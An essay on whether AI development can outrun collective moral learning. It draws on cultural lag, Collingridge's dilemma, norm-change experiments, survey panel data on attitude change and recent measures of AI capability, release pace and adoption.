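# Can AI Development Outrun Collective Moral Learning?

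## What does it mean for technology to outrun moral learning?

A new technology changes what people can do to and for one another, and a society then needs time to find out which uses do harm, argue about them and agree on rules. Technology outruns moral learning when it spreads or changes again before that work is finished, so that people live with it under rules made for something else, or under none. Sociologists, philosophers and lawyers have described versions of this problem for about a century, in relation to factories, cars, nuclear weapons and genetic testing. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the problem more pressing because the capabilities of AI systems now change within months and the companies that build them compete with one another.

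### Norms, laws and moral learning

A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who breaks it. A moral norm is a rule that people think is right in itself, so they would call breaking it wrong even if nobody else followed it and nobody was watching. A law is a rule that a state makes and enforces.

Drivers may avoid using their phones because of a social norm, a moral norm or the law. A driver who leaves the phone in a bag because the passengers would object is following a social norm. A driver who leaves it there even when alone, believing no message is worth the risk to a cyclist, is following a moral norm. A driver who would happily text but fears the fine is obeying the law. Most people have some mixture of these motives and rarely need to sort them out.

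Moral learning is the process by which a society notices a harm or wrong, argues about it, tests responses and settles on better-founded norms. For phone use while driving, this process includes crash reports, disputes over whether hands-free calls are any safer, campaigns, bans and eventually a view that most drivers share. If everyone started texting at the wheel and stopped minding, the norm would change, but this wouldn't be moral learning because the new norm wouldn't be better founded.

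Law and moral norms can each lag behind the other. Passengers could think texting at the wheel reckless before any legislature had banned it, and drivers could still read messages at red lights without embarrassment years after a ban. In the introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), the philosopher Andrew Askland writes that law influences behaviour more easily when it reinforces what people already do, and that most criminal law elaborates on norms against assault, theft and fraud that people already share. Other laws, such as those setting the side of the road on which people drive, are pure conventions, and a state can settle them quickly because any consistent answer will do. But a quick answer to whether an employer may let software reject job applicants may be wrong.

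### Cultural lag, the dilemma of control and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in 1922. He distinguished material culture, such as machines and factories, from what he called adaptive culture, the customs, beliefs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to material things. He argued that in modern societies material conditions usually change first and adaptive culture follows after a delay, during which the two fit badly.

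Ogburn's main test was industrial injury in the United States. Under the common law of negligence, an injured worker had to sue and prove the employer was at fault, which was tolerable when tools were simple and accidents few. Ogburn judged from figures on coal, railways and employment that by 1850–70 industry was injuring enough people to need near-automatic compensation. Most states adopted such a system only in the 1910s, so he put the lag at about half a century. He estimated, by applying later accident rates to earlier years, that some 300,000 men died in industrial work in the forty years after 1870.

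Ogburn attributed this delay to obstacles such as the division of society into classes, since workers felt the need for change but legislatures representing everybody had to make it. Ignorance does not explain the delay, because Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884. Finding a better rule and getting a society to adopt it are separate steps, and either can be slow.

The British historian of science David Collingridge shifted attention from customs to control. In his 1980 statement of the problem, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, people can still control a technology early in its life but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a technology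 become evident only as people build it into products, deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. Those same steps make it hard to change. For Collingridge, knowledge of consequences lags behind the technology, and people's power to act on that knowledge shrinks while they wait for it.

As Genus and Stirling explain, his main remedy was to make decisions easier to correct, rather than to improve forecasting. He wanted several options kept open, low fixed costs, and mistakes that show up early and are cheap to fix. He studied nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle as technologies that are hard to correct, because long lead times, large units and specialised infrastructure make every error expensive. He also saw competition as an obstacle, because firms or countries that compete to perfect one favoured design stop looking at alternatives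 and become less able to criticise their own course.

The pacing problem, the subject of the 2011 book by Gary Marchant and colleagues, is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and ethics meant to govern it. Peter French's foreword deals mainly with ethics. A utilitarian, who judges an act by its total effect on happiness, has to estimate whom a technology will affect and how, and French doubts that anyone in the 1960s could have done this for the military computer networks that grew into the internet. Marchant's chapter argued that many statutes are written as if the world will not change, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have meanwhile become slower. In 1990, for example, the US Congress tied a graduated set of clean-air duties to the existing ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five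 years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the duties no longer made sense.

Marchant saw two basic ways to close the gap, slowing science or making law more adaptable. Based on history, he thought science was highly unlikely to be slowed for technologies with economic or military value. He therefore focused on adaptable law, such as sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. Anyone who now proposes to slow AI has to explain why that judgement was wrong or why AI is an exception.

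### The argument in four premises

The rules on industrial injury came late, but they were still useful because factories in 1915 injured people in much the same ways as in 1870. Ogburn did foresee that lags would accumulate if inventions kept coming faster. The argument about AI extends that worry and depends on four premises.

1. AI changes fast in the ways that matter. Capability can change without deployment, which means putting a system into use, and deployment without much diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday work and life. The premise needs speed in whichever of these raises new moral questions.
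2. Competition stops developers from waiting. A company that would like to pause expects a rival to take its place, so its pause would cost it its position and gain society little time.
3. Moral learning needs a minimum of time and experience. People must live with a technology for a while before they know what it does to them, and a norm then needs further time to win followers.
4. Learning that comes too late cannot fully repair the result. By then people have built investments, habits and interests around the technology, a process called entrenchment, or have suffered harms that nobody can undo. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes so fixed that later learning can no longer change it.

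Moral learning about a technology runs from a society's first real experience of it to a settled norm. The technology outruns this learning if it becomes very hard to change before the norm is settled. A technology can therefore improve very quickly and do little damage, provided people can still alter it or give it up. A society can also fall behind if changes large enough to raise new questions come faster than it can settle norms, because it then keeps settling norms for systems that nobody uses any more. Nobody has measured how long moral learning takes for AI as a whole, and the time surely differs from one question to another. People may quickly condemn a fraud that uses a cloned voice but need much longer to decide what a child's friendship with a chatbot should be like.

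If all four premises hold, societies will often reach their moral conclusions about AI when it is no longer easy to act on them, and no single developer can prevent this by being scrupulous. This is a reason for collective action to lengthen E, shorten L, or both. It is not enough to justify any particular delay, because a delay postpones benefits as well as harms and helps only if people use the time to learn.

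The argument weakens in a different way depending on which premise fails. If AI capabilities advance quickly but diffuse slowly, most people encounter the technology at a pace they can cope with. That leaves Collingridge's dilemma in its ordinary form and a sharper worry about the few uses that don't require diffusion, such as a single group using a dangerous capability.

If competition constrains developers less than they say, the gap may be just as wide, but developers are responsible for it in a way they otherwise would not be, because they could wait and have chosen not to. Persuasion and public pressure might then work without a treaty or a law.

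If moral learning can happen much faster than it has in the past, the sensible response is to invest in it and leave the pace of technology alone.

The stakes depend most on the premise about repair. Without it, a society that learns late suffers harm only until it catches up, though that harm can be large. Compensation laws repaired the American system of dealing with injuries, but they did nothing for the men who had died before the states passed them.

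### Objections to the idea of lag

Many scholars dislike the word "lag" because it suggests that technology sets the direction and morality ought to catch up. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, object that parts of a culture can change at different rates without one of them being behind, and that the metaphor leaves people no choice but to keep chasing material change. They add that culture often leads. Ogburn himself later cited the early years of Buddhism in India as a time when religion drove change in other parts of the culture. Critics also called the concept subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, though it stayed popular from the 1920s to the 1950s. Their criticism was fair. Ogburn could date the compensation laws from the record, but his starting date of 1850–70 was a judgement about when the laws should have come.

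Defenders of the argument can accept nearly all of this. Moral learning as defined above may lead people to conclude that they should redesign a technology, restrict it or leave it alone, so it involves no duty to catch up. Briggle and Mitcham themselves quote the writer Alvin Toffler in favour of "accelerating, or decelerating change selectively." The charge of subjectivity is harder to answer, because anyone who says that learning came late must say what the better norm was. That is a moral judgement, and it is easier to make about factory deaths than about a practice whose harms people still dispute.

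Another objection is that technology and moral learning do not develop separately, as the image of a race implies. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, gave Oxford's Clarendon lectures on this theme in November 2025. According to the abstract, published as the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26*, the view that facts and artefacts come first and norms afterwards "profoundly misrepresents" how they are related. Law, science and technology make one another. In a conversation described in Oxford Faculty of Law's *Science, Technology and the Law* (2026), she also questioned the political theories behind the legal protection of invention. Patent law illustrates her point well, since it is in place before the invention and affects what people try to invent. The contraceptive pill shows influence in both directions. Activists with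 social and moral aims drove its development, and by separating sex from pregnancy, the pill changed sexual morals far beyond what they had expected.

*Does Technology Evolve More Quickly Than Ethical and Legal Norms?*, an essay on the blog The Frailest Thing, offers a historical version of this objection. It argues that technology appears to outpace ethics because modern economic and political life had already weakened the communities in which people once worked out and upheld shared rules. The essay puts more weight on scale than on speed, since new technologies operate at a size that local communities cannot match. If the essay is right, slowing AI would do little good by itself, because the institutions that should use the extra time are missing.

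Technology and norms can shape each other and still change at different speeds. The values of a few developers and investors can shape an AI system within months, while those of the people who will live with it may take years to do so, if they ever do. Jasanoff's account makes it more natural to ask whose norms get into the technology early, which is arguably a better question than whether norms in general are late. On this account, a technology can also change the standards by which people judge it, as information technologies may be doing with trust and truth, in which case a society has no fixed norm to arrive at.

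Legal scholars raise a more practical doubt, that existing law may already cover new technology. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that general rules on injury, contract, property and crime can govern AI as they governed earlier inventions, because "Fraud is still fraud." He describes a cycle of wonder, fear and legislation that runs from the printing press to ChatGPT, and notes that there were more than 150 bills on AI in the 118th US Congress alone. He says that lawmakers who rush to write rules for one technology are guessing at a future they cannot know, and that the resulting rules favour the large firms that help write them and are hard to update. The ozone case supports him, since the provision that aged so badly was highly specific. The phone example does too, because a driver who swerves while texting may be guilty of careless driving even if no statute mentions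 phones.

Ogburn's history is the best reply to Dickinson. American workers had a general law of negligence throughout the half-century of lag, and judges adapted it to industry by developing defences under which an employer owed nothing if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had also been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow worker's mistake. In New York in the first decade of the twentieth century, even after a reforming statute, insurers reported paying in about one in eight injury cases. A general rule can cover a new situation and still produce bad results for decades. It also relies on what a society already counts as a wrong, so it works well for old wrongs done by new means but poorly where people have not yet decided whether anyone has been wronged.

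The pacing problem can also serve as an argument against regulation. Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute, wrote in The Bridge (2018) that many advocates of innovation would see it as a "pacing benefit" and that their intuition was generally sound. He argued that rigid rules cannot keep up and that innovators who dislike them can move to friendlier countries. He still wanted some oversight, because some harms may be serious, but he preferred "soft law" such as industry standards and agency guidance. He also argued that the public adapts quickly. People are often alarmed by a new device at first, but they soon use it daily and expect better ones, which makes it very hard for politicians to take it away.

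Thierer's description of the public is plausible, but it does not show that people have learned anything morally. They may have weighed the technology and found their fears mistaken, or they may just have got used to it. Thierer counts the difficulty of taking a popular product away as a healthy check on regulators, while Collingridge called it entrenchment. They describe much the same fact but disagree about how often a society will come to regret what it can no longer easily change. If such regrets are rare, or the mistakes can still be corrected without much trouble, learning by trial and error in the market is a reasonable policy, and fast technology may even help by supplying more trials. But where one bad error could be permanent, the fast pace is a reason for restraint before deployment.

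## How do moral norms form, and how long does it take?

Whether AI development can outrun moral learning depends on how long that learning takes and whether people can speed it up. In the past, people have sometimes agreed on a norm within months, but only after recognising a wrong and finding a workable alternative. Those two steps often took more than ten years, and sometimes half a century.

### From a noticed harm to a settled norm

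The norm against smoking in shared spaces went through the whole process. In 1950 researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence linking cigarettes to lung cancer, and in 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes the disease. This evidence concerned the danger to smokers themselves, so it did not yet give other people grounds for complaint. Non-smokers, including flight attendants, objected to breathing other people's smoke, and in 1981 a large Japanese study found that non-smoking women married to heavy smokers had higher rates of lung cancer than those married to non-smokers. Terms like "passive smoking" helped people see smoke as a harm to others rather than a nuisance. Airlines and restaurants tried separate sections, but smoke drifted between them. The US Congress banned smoking on short domestic flights in 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights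 in 1990, and Ireland banned it in workplaces, including pubs, in 2004.

Generally, people notice a harm, those affected get a hearing, someone names the wrong, people try alternatives, support reaches a critical mass, and institutions write the result into rules. These steps overlap and don't always come in this order. Sometimes people can't get a hearing until they have a name for what happened to them. Many American women had left jobs because of a boss's advances, but they had no common term for such treatment until activists in Ithaca, New York, began to speak of "sexual harassment" in 1975. The Supreme Court accepted sexual harassment as a form of sex discrimination eleven years later.

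Philosophers disagree about what moves a society through these steps. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011) and *Moral Progress* (2021), treats morality as something people invented to live together, and moral progress as solving the problems that arise when they do. On his account, societies go wrong mainly by shutting out the people they harm, or by bringing them up to accept their place so that they don't complain. He proposes that everyone affected discuss the problem, using the best available information, and look for an outcome they can all live with. Kitcher thinks past progress was slow and depended heavily on luck, and that societies could do better by deliberately looking for complaints.

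In a 2014 lecture on Britain's abolition of slavery, Elizabeth Anderson is less confident that conversation alone can change moral norms. She argues that power biases moral reasoning, because people who gain from a practice find it easy to believe it is right. Those who suffer from it, and their allies, have to use petitions, boycotts and sometimes revolt to make it hard to defend or continue. She also adopts John Stuart Mill and John Dewey's idea of experiments in living, in which people adopt a new rule and find out what life under it is like. British campaigners formed their committee against the slave trade in 1787. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

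If Kitcher is right, a society could save years by asking the right people early. But if Anderson is right, people spend much of that time gaining enough power to be heard, and no well-run inquiry can replace that. Smoking fits both accounts, because non-smokers needed a hearing but also had to apply pressure, since tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence.

People may keep following a social norm after changing their minds about it because, as the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues, their willingness depends on what they expect others to do and approve of. Someone who privately dislikes a norm may obey it because she thinks others approve, and if many people are in her position, the norm survives with little support. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Such a norm can collapse quickly once people learn what others think, whereas one that people sincerely believe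 in will last until someone changes their minds.

Governments can behave in much the same way. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink argued in 1998 that campaigners, or "norm entrepreneurs", first persuade a small number of states. Once about a third of states have joined, a "norm cascade" follows, in which others join to protect their reputation even if few of their own citizens demand it. Eventually the norm becomes so ordinary that hardly anyone argues about it. An international campaign against anti-personnel landmines began in 1992. By May 1997 about 60 states supported a ban, and that December more than 120 signed a treaty. The campaign took about five years to win the treaty, but it began only after armies had been laying these mines in large numbers for nearly five decades, since the Second World War.

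### How technology changes morals

A new technology can start this process by causing harm. It can also change what people think is right without any campaign. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra described six mechanisms by which this happens and grouped them under decisions, relationships and perception (recounted in Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025, *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*).

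Two of the mechanisms affect decisions. A technology can add or remove options, as the mechanical ventilator did by letting doctors keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working. It can also change the drawbacks of a choice, as contraception did by lowering the risk of pregnancy from sex outside marriage. Three more affect relationships. A technology can make new kinds possible, such as friendships between people who never meet. It can change what people in a relationship expect of each other, so that a slow reply to a message starts to seem rude. It can also shift power from one party to another, as phone cameras did by letting citizens record the police. The remaining mechanism changes perception, through new information or new ways of picturing things. Ultrasound let parents see a fetus as a separate being and let doctors treat it as a possible patient.

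According to *Pistols, pills, pork and ploughs* (Hopster, Arora and colleagues, 2022), several of these mechanisms may have helped to end duelling in Britain. Aristocrats had long fought with swords, which took training that few other men had. Over the eighteenth century duellists turned to pistols, which needed less skill, so businessmen and tradesmen could fight too. Duels also became less deadly, because early pistols were inaccurate and duellists agreed to stand further apart. Few men carried pistols, so someone had to fetch them, which gave tempers time to cool and friends time to step in. As the middle classes took up duelling, it lost its value as a mark of gentlemanly honour. The press mocked it, and by the mid-nineteenth century it had died out.

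Nobody introduced the pistol to end duelling, so this would be an unplanned moral change. But the historical claim is open to doubt. Robert Shoemaker, the historian who supplies most of the details, found that the great majority of London duellists were still gentlemen at the end of the eighteenth century. He gives more weight to a gentler ideal of gentlemanly behaviour and to other ways of defending a reputation, such as going to court or publishing a statement in a newspaper. On either account, the change took several generations.

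The contraceptive pill had quicker effects, partly because it directly reduced the risk of pregnancy from sex and partly because a movement was ready to use it. American regulators approved it in 1960. Worldwide, the number of people using contraception of any kind rose from about 30 million in the early 1960s to about 900 million in the mid-1990s. Hopster and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Americans who called premarital sex "not wrong at all" rose from 29% in the early 1970s to 55% in the 2010s. They do not treat the pill as the only cause, since individualism and women's paid work were also growing.

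During this shift many people were unsure what to think. Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, describe students and staff at a Californian university who were still debating in the late 1960s whether the campus health service should supply the pill. Doctors argued about whether it counted as medical treatment when women took it for social reasons. Many Black women distrusted birth control programmes because of a history of coercion, but they also had to resist Black nationalist leaders who wanted them to have more children. These groups faced different moral questions about the pill at different times, so a single date for when society "caught up" with it would hide most of that variation.

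According to Hopster and colleagues, the list of six mechanisms leaves out the development of new concepts, which takes time. New facts often have no clear moral meaning until people have concepts for them. They illustrate this with brain death. The ventilator created patients whose hearts were beating but whose brains showed no activity. Doctors could now switch off the machine or remove organs for transplant, but it was unclear whether either was morally permissible. The concept of brain death let people answer both questions while keeping the rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead.

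Nickel and colleagues trace how long the concept of brain death took to develop. Doctors began using mechanical ventilators in the early 1950s. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of comatose patients he encountered in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them or rate them." Anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance in 1957, and he replied that it was for doctors to define death. Two American newspapers drew opposite conclusions from his reply. A symposium of doctors and other specialists in 1966 could not agree on whether to redefine death. A committee at Harvard Medical School finally published criteria in 1968, and most of the profession soon accepted them. The process took about fifteen years, even though it involved a fairly small group of experts who had patients in front of them and a strong reason to decide.

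It is less clear how far this example generalises. Hopster and his co-authors find it plausible that every genuine moral change involves judgements about how to apply moral concepts, but they don't try to prove it, and they need only the weaker claim that this often happens. The expectation of a quick reply to messages seems to have developed without any new concept. Hopster and his co-authors also point out that an old concept can slow moral change when people insist that it still covers a new case. A new concept can also be introduced too easily. Critics complained that a wish for more organs had influenced the Harvard criteria and that the committee's philosophy was shallow.

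### How a minority overturns a norm

Once people have an alternative, a committed minority can sometimes win over the rest. Estimates of the size needed used to range from 10% to 40% of a population, based mostly on theory and observation. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and both had to name a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on a single name. The experimenters then added people instructed to always use the same alternative name.

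In the five groups where this minority made up less than 25% of the total, it failed, and on average only 6% of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, the minority made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the group adopted the new name each time. In one comparison, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal figure, since their model predicts a higher threshold when people remember more of their past encounters. Later models show the same general pattern. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), thresholds typically fall between 20% and 30% but depend on how people are connected and how they think. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) adds that a larger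 minority overturns a convention sooner.

However, the name for a face is a convention, and nobody in the experiment thought the old name was morally right. The minority was also fully committed from the start, whereas in public life, finding and persuading that first quarter of the population may be the slowest part. The experiment does not show how long that takes.

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied something closer to a harmful norm. They placed 1,020 students in 54 groups, usually of 20 people, who repeatedly met in pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. The members' payoffs then changed to favour green, one person at a time in random order, and everyone knew this was happening. When two people chose different colours, both paid a penalty.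 Each person's penalty grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other colour, so those who switched early paid the most.

Their model gives a tipping threshold, the share of the group that must switch before it pays everyone else who now prefers green to follow:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

Here b is what a person gains by choosing the preferred colour, and p is the largest possible penalty for failing to match. The threshold is 43% if the gain is 14% of the penalty, and 30% if the gain is 40% of the penalty. None of the six groups with a 43% threshold changed its norm, but all six with a 30% threshold did, as did five of the six with a 23% threshold. When participants chose the penalties themselves, they set them so high that five of six groups stayed with blue, although everyone would eventually have been better off with green.

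The experimenters also tried three ways of helping groups with a threshold of 43% to change. Five of six groups changed after a poll of members' preferred colours, and four of six changed after receiving public information about what people in similar groups preferred. Only one of six changed when members received instant information about what others were choosing. This fast feedback seems to have discouraged people from going first, because it mainly showed them that everyone else was still conforming. With only six groups in each condition, the results barely distinguish the poll from the public information, but they give stronger evidence that the poll worked better than instant feedback. Faster communication may therefore do little to help a society that wants to drop a bad norm unless people use it to reveal what they would prefer.

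### Which steps can go faster

Finding out what other people think can take only days. A government or campaign can run a poll, publish the result and correct a false belief about what most people want. It can also look for the people affected by a technology instead of waiting for them to organise. Lawmakers can pass a rule in weeks if they already agree. Naming a wrong is harder to schedule, but if others have already worked on the problem, a committee can bring their scattered discussions together, as the Harvard doctors did.

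Other steps depend on events in people's lives. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, so discussion in 1920 could not have replaced the later evidence. If a technology affects how children develop, its full effects will be visible only once they are adults. Research can give early warnings, and people can sometimes learn from a similar technology, but they can still be wrong about what living with the new one will be like.

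Experience with a technology can correct people's fears about it as well as their hopes. When the home pregnancy test was new, many doctors worried that women would misread it, and in 1976 one practitioner called for a law to limit such "potentially dangerous" kits. The worry had some basis, because the early tests were complicated. But many women later described how much they valued learning the result in private and deciding what to do before telling anyone. Nickel and colleagues report that women who bought the test initially risked gossip about their sex lives, but that this stigma gradually gave way to respect for women who took charge of their own bodies. Such evidence comes only from use, which is one reason critics oppose delaying a technology's release.

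### How often adults change their minds

Social pressure can change what people do before it changes what they believe. Belief also matters for a moral norm, and adults seem to change their beliefs rather little on familiar questions. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) examined 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to see whether changes lasted. They used data from between 2006 and 2014, when the same people answered the same questions three times over four years.

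They reasoned that if people revise their views for good, their most recent answer should be the best guide to the next one. If they have settled views and merely waver, an older answer should be just as good a guide. The model is

expected third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

The constant α sets the general level, and β measures how well the first two answers predict the third. The important quantity is φ, the weight on the more recent of those two answers. A φ of 0.5 indicates settled views, and one close to 1 indicates lasting change.

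One question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. If all of these changes were temporary or mistakes, about half of them, or 129, would be expected to give the changed answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The evidence for lasting change is therefore the excess of about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample.

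Most of the other measures gave similar results. About 40% showed no sign of lasting change, and for most of the rest, fewer than 1% of people seemed to have changed for good in two years. No measure went above 5%. Where lasting change differed by age, it was mostly among people under about 30. Gay rights were the main exception among moral questions, since all six measures showed lasting change among adults. Kiley and Vaisey connect this to the issue's prominence and to political leaders changing their own positions at the time.

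Their method may make people look more settled than they are. Errors in recording an answer look just like passing changes of mind, and if the whole population moves in one direction, the constant in the equation absorbs the movement. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) therefore applied a different statistical method to the same measures, analysing each group of respondents separately. Settled views explained the answers better in 71% of 536 comparisons and lasting change did so in 16%, with the rest unclear. A model in which neither individuals nor the average moved fitted 83% of the cases acceptably. This makes a large, hidden movement of the whole population unlikely for most questions, at least within four years.

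But four years may be too short to see how people change. In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used six panel studies that followed people for much longer, and found strong support for the view that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life, partly because of what happens to them. The changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. These findings are compatible with the shorter studies if adults change slowly and mostly when their circumstances change.

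Other parts of culture may also change more slowly than people assume. In *The pace of modern culture* (2020), Ben Lambert and colleagues used biologists' measures of evolution to compare pop songs, novels, cars and medical articles with populations of animals such as finches, moths and snails. The cultural products changed at roughly the same pace as the animals. These products are too different from moral norms for the study to show how fast norms change, but it does weaken the assumption that anything cultural must change quickly.

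### Change by generational replacement

If adults rarely change their minds, public opinion can still shift as older people die and younger people with different views reach adulthood. Suppose that one sixtieth of the adult population is replaced each year, and that 70% of the newcomers but only 30% of those who leave hold a certain view. Support for the view then rises each year by

(1/60) × (70 − 30) ≈ 0.67 percentage points

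At that rate, support takes 15 years to rise from 40% to 50%. The calculation assumes both percentages stay the same. Over a longer period, the people leaving would become more favourable to the view, so the yearly gain would shrink.

Support for a view can change substantially even if only a few of the remaining adults change their minds. Kiley and Vaisey found that for most questions, fewer than 1% of people permanently changed their minds in two years. If 1% did so and all moved in the same direction, support would rise or fall by half a percentage point a year. The highest rate in the study, 5% in two years, could add 2.5 points a year.

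| Net change among existing adults | Total change in support per year | Time from 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points a year away from the view | 0.17 points | 60 years |
| None | 0.67 points | 15 years |
| 0.5 points a year towards the view | 1.17 points | about 8.6 years |
| 2.5 points a year towards the view | 3.17 points | about 3.2 years |

Acceptance of premarital sex rose 26 points in roughly forty years, or close to 0.65 points a year. Replacement alone could produce a change of that size, but that doesn't prove it did. Opposition to interracial marriage fell somewhat faster. Kiley and Vaisey note that more than 40% of American adults supported a law against it in 1972, and that three decades later so few did that the survey dropped the question. Smoking declined more slowly, from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 12% in 2022, or roughly half a point a year, though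 addiction as well as opinion kept the smoking rate up.

Support for same-sex marriage grew much faster. In Gallup polls, 27% of Americans supported legal recognition in 1996 and 60% did in 2015, a rise of about 1.7 percentage points a year. Replacing one sixtieth of adults each year could produce that rate only if every new adult supported same-sex marriage and everyone they replaced opposed it. Many adults must therefore have changed their minds, as the survey evidence on gay rights suggests. Even this unusually quick change took nearly two decades, and activists had been working on gay rights for much longer. By contrast, Kiley and Vaisey attribute the growing support for legal marijuana in the same period mainly to replacement, although their later analysis found some lasting change among adults in at least one group of respondents.

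A new technology may not fit these estimates well. Replacement changes opinion only if newcomers think differently from the people they replace, and they may not think differently about a new technology until some of them have grown up with it. A child who first used a chatbot at ten, in 2023, will become an adult in 2031. But adults may have no settled view to give up. Kiley and Vaisey found a few questions on which older people showed more lasting change than younger ones, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. They suggest that some people had not needed an opinion until later in life. Adults of any age might similarly form views about a new technology fairly quickly once it affects them.

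## How fast is AI moving, and which kind of speed matters?

The argument's first premise is that AI changes fast in the ways that matter. The speed of AI can mean at least four things: how quickly its capabilities improve, how often companies release new models, how quickly people adopt them, and how soon society feels the effects. These speeds differ widely. By one measure, AI's skill at research doubles in about three months, while economists still cannot say how much AI has raised productivity. People may therefore disagree about whether society has time to learn because they are citing different speeds, even if each is correct.

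### Where moral questions come in

A capability can raise a moral question before anyone uses it. Once a model can find serious flaws in other people's software, its developer has to decide whom to warn and who may use the model. Releasing an imperfect product raises questions about who should bear its risks, such as whether a company may offer a companion chatbot to thirteen-year-olds before anyone has studied how it affects them.

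Other questions appear only when many people use a system. A teacher can call it cheating if one student has a chatbot write an essay, but if most of the class does it, the teacher has to reconsider what essays are for, and the students who still write their own may get worse marks for it. Effects on society may take even longer to appear. A law firm that buys software to do the work of junior lawyers may wrong nobody, but if every firm does so, a generation of graduates may have no way into the profession, and someone has to decide what they are owed.

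### The speed of capability

In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured a capability that affects the pace of AI itself, the skill of planning experiments in AI research. In each of eight tasks, the model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it on a single AI chip, and the model used the results to plan the next one. It could use up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two to a task, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline. The main measure is

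compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed to reach a score) / (computing time the model needed to reach it)

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The quality of the models' final results, regardless of the computing time used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. Doubling every three months gives a 16-fold increase over a year, while doubling every 14.6 months gives about a 1.8-fold increase. Both rates come from the same experiment, but the faster one measures how efficiently models reach a given result, not how quickly their research is improving.

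The tasks were also unusually tidy. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the multipliers of the two models they tried fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. They found no wholly new component in any of the 540 submissions they classified, but they found none in the human experts' submissions either. They did not test whether models can choose a problem worth solving. In political economy, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading scholar's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

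Even so, capability has moved faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and predicted a best score of 32% by the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

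Forecasters have sometimes been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the median forecasts for 2025 were close on several tests, including FrontierMath, but 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Still, working out norms before a capability arrives requires knowing roughly when it will arrive, and the researchers' guess about mathematics seems to have been wrong by almost three decades. An error that large makes Collingridge's preference for decisions that are easy to correct look wise.

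### The speed of release

Companies now release AI models only days apart. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, a public ranking, added Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September 2026 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon two days later. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and by early October 2026 its GPT-6 Astra was near the top of the same ranking.

This leaves little time to examine each model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. That may be enough to learn much about what a model can do, but a study of how a chatbot affects teenagers might need to follow them for a year or more. By then they would probably be using a different model.

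Frequent releases matter less if the new model raises the same questions as the old one. A norm against cloning someone's voice to commit fraud doesn't need revising each time the cloning improves. A release causes trouble when it changes the kind of thing people can do with AI, for example when a chatbot that used to suggest a purchase can now make one.

### The speed of diffusion

People have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports national surveys in the United States showing that 45% of people aged 18 to 64 were using it by late 2024. Among employed respondents, 27% had used it for work in the previous week, but only 10% had done so every working day. Workers used it for 1% to 7% of all work hours and reported time savings equal to 1.4% of total hours.

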